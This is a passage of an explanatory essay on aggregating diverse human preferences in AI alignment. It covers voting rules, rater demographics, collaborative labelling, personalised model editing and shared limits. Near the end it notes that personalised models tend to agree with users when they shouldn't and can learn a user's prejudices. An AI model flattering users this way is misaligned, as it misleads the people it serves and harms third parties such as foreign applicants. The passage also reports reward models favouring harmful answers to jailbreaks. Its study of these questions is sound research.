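| C | 22.5% | 0 |

B has the highest Borda count, although most people prefer A to both of the others. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support". It can protect a minority from an answer they hate, but it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Some developers first reduce each pair to its majority choice and discard the minority's votes. This produces Copeland's rule instead, which counts the contests in the last column and selects A.

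Borda count also depends on which answers people see. If C is a clumsier wording of B, it adds nothing to the choice, but removing it would make A beat B by 55 to 45. This can easily happen because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the set, but someone has to define resemblance.

People can also gain by misreporting. If the 55 pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%.

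The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model has to score all answers with one formula, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a model reverses a preference that everyone shares.

Developers can at least look for hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement came from the raters' instructions, so the test doesn't show how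 well the method handles conflicting values.

### Collaborative alignment

One user's lessons can damage another's even when the two users agree. Suppose one person teaches a program that religion is neutral in tone, with examples such as "I'm Muslim". The program may then label "I love Islam" as neutral, which breaks another person's lesson that "I love" is positive. In 2023, Khani and Ribeiro, in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, called this interference and proposed an early method for limiting it, CoAlign. Each user teaches one concept, such as the neutrality of religion:

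1. The user labels a few examples, and software trains a small local model on them. A shared global model learns from everyone's data.
2. GPT-3 writes similar sentences, and the software favours those on which the local and global models disagree.
3. The user labels these sentences or rejects them as irrelevant. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong.
4. The cycle repeats until the software finds no more disagreements.

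The software then compares the new global model with the local models for all earlier concepts. If it finds a new disagreement, it prompts for more labels. Software engineers do something similar when they rerun old tests after changing a program.

Khani and Ribeiro tested this on a program that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They taught it one concept, added a second, and labelled 50 examples on which the program had changed its answer. With CoAlign, adding the second concept turned 7 right answers into wrong ones, compared with 24 for AdaTest, an earlier tool. For another pair of concepts, the figures were 9 and 18. These counts cover only changed answers, so they aren't overall error rates.

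Khani and Ribeiro also tested CoAlign with misleading starting data, in which every review mentioning skin was negative and every review mentioning battery life was positive. A more accurate model supplied the labels in this test. CoAlign reached 94.5% accuracy on a balanced set of such reviews, while collecting more of the same biased data gave 80.7%. When they instead chose examples from a fixed pool, CoAlign did only slightly better than picking the examples the model was least sure about (91.9% against 91.6% in one test).

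In a small pilot, four people taught concepts of their own for five to seven rounds. The questions were increasingly about borderline cases, until the users themselves couldn't say which label was right.

CoAlign assumes that every sentence has one correct label. It can reveal that two users want different labels, but it doesn't decide between them, so it wouldn't settle the dispute over answers A and B. Khani and Ribeiro also acknowledge that CoAlign has no safeguard against a user who teaches something harmful. They tested it only on classification.

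### Who gives the feedback

Preference data from a pool of raters can fail to record where they disagree. For HH-RLHF, 115 people supplied 169,352 comparisons, with one person per request. The published data doesn't show who made which choice, so nobody can tell from it where two raters would have disagreed.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons of AI answers, made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see where people disagree. People also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which leaves developers less to guess about their reasons.

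The dataset also changes which answers people see. Some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, even a representative group of raters can't show that anyone wanted a religious answer. To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and ran 21 language models on the same everyday requests. The models' English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range the models covered.

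Researchers usually collect candidate answers by sampling several independently, but sets of four collected this way included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Fine-tuning on these more varied sets steered models towards chosen values in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, while fine-tuning on the independently sampled sets had almost no effect. The same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied candidates but not whether people liked the outcome.

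The choice of raters also affects a model's behaviour. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to requests about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal and conservative raters showed similar differences in emotional awareness, as did models trained on White and Black raters. The gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, so a separate model for each group would still fail to reflect many of their differences.

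Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on majority votes by 0.158, and training only on answers where all raters agreed by 0.039. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, but that probably isn't the main reason it did better, because averaging the ratings for each answer worked nearly as well (0.229).

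Some disagreement is just noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistent raters were more permissive about harm, and that excluding their ratings changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. Keeping all the ratings therefore preserves careless answers as well as minority views.

It isn't obvious which differences a representative pool should cover. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British users under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that, across Europe, models matched opinion best in Sweden and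 worst in Bulgaria, a larger gap than any within a single social or demographic factor. A pool balanced by age in two countries could therefore still miss large differences between countries.

### One model for everyone

The best argument for a single shared model is that everyone gets the same treatment and outsiders can inspect it. If it gives bad advice about Pell Grants, a researcher can find the fault and the developers can fix it for all users at once. Pooling users' feedback also dilutes individual prejudice and carelessness.

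Training on pooled preferences disadvantages people whose views are in the minority, and adding their data doesn't always help. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model Bielik towards the five demographic groups whose views it matched worst, all American. Afterwards, the five worst-matched groups all consisted of elderly Chinese people, and the mismatch for one of them had risen by 251%. The average for the groups that weren't targeted didn't change significantly, so it hid this increase. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning on German data improved the match with survey answers in 42.5% of comparisons between demographic groups and worsened it in 49.7%.

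A shared model that learns from everyday use may also learn mostly from its busiest users. Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate notes attached to posts, also relies on voluntary ratings, though they aren't AI training data here. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that 20% of users gave about 80% of the ratings, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the top 10% gave 61.5%.

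If ten of the 40 people who prefer B supplied 61.5% of the comparisons, and everyone else shared the rest equally, B would win 74% of comparisons. If the ten busiest people preferred A instead, A would win 83%. Neither result reflects how many people hold a view or how much they care. Developers could give each person equal weight, but they would have to record who gave which feedback.

### A model for each user

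Personalisation would give all 100 employees the answer they prefer, for an average value of (60 × 1 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 4.6, which no single answer can achieve. Personalisation also suits matters of taste, such as one doctor's preference for bullet points.

Training a separate model for everyone is expensive, so researchers have looked for smaller changes. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats a preference like a fact stored in the model. If a user's favourite food is ice cream, the software makes a small change to the weights so that the model gives that answer when asked about her favourite food. The edit uses a cluster of related terms so that it still works when she words the question differently.

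The researchers tested several editing methods on direct questions ("What's my food preference?") and indirect ones ("What should I have for dessert tonight?"). ROME, an existing method that changes the part of a model where a fact seems to be stored, did well on direct questions but failed on rephrased and indirect ones. A restricted form of fine-tuning did better on those. Huang and colleagues also report that edited models kept following a preference in long conversations, where a model given the preference only in its prompt may stop following it. Their illustration shows such a model recommending oysters to someone with a shellfish allergy.

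The preferences came from invented personas, and an AI model judged the answers. Most of the questions tested whether a model remembers something simple about the user. A stored note can also hold that information, and is easier to correct.

The main danger of personalisation is that a model can learn a user's prejudices as accurately as their tastes. If a manager always edits replies to foreign applicants to make them colder, his assistant will learn to do the same, and no other user's feedback will counteract it. Models that receive a user's profile also tend to agree with that user more often when they shouldn't. And when each person has a different model, outsiders can't easily check what any of them has learned.

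### Shared limits with personal settings

Developers can combine the two by fixing some rules for everyone and letting users adjust the rest. Ruth could choose how long her emails are, but not switch off a rule against deceiving suppliers. The fixed rules protect people who never train the model. Tom, for example, receives Ruth's emails, but her feedback doesn't include his preferences, so a model that learns only from her isn't trained to take account of them.

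People can challenge the limits only if they are public. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's written rules for its models as a public reference point that people can critique and help improve. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the rules, and changed some rules where people disagreed. This is more open than leaving the choice implicit in a reward model. But a survey of that size can't represent every country well, and even when most people agree, a minority may object strongly, like the 40 people who wanted B.

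Someone also has to decide what counts as a limit, what counts as a setting, and which people to ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who apply the designers' own standards, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have the authority to decide. A company that wants its own standards applied can reasonably drop a rater who departs from them, but if raters are included because they have a right to a say, dropping those who disagree denies them that right.

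For a general assistant, combining shared limits with personal settings seems the best of the three approaches, provided the limits mainly cover harm to other people and serious harm to the user. If developers turn every majority taste into a limit, they recreate the problems of a single shared model. But with too few limits, a user can train her assistant to mislead people who have no way to correct it.
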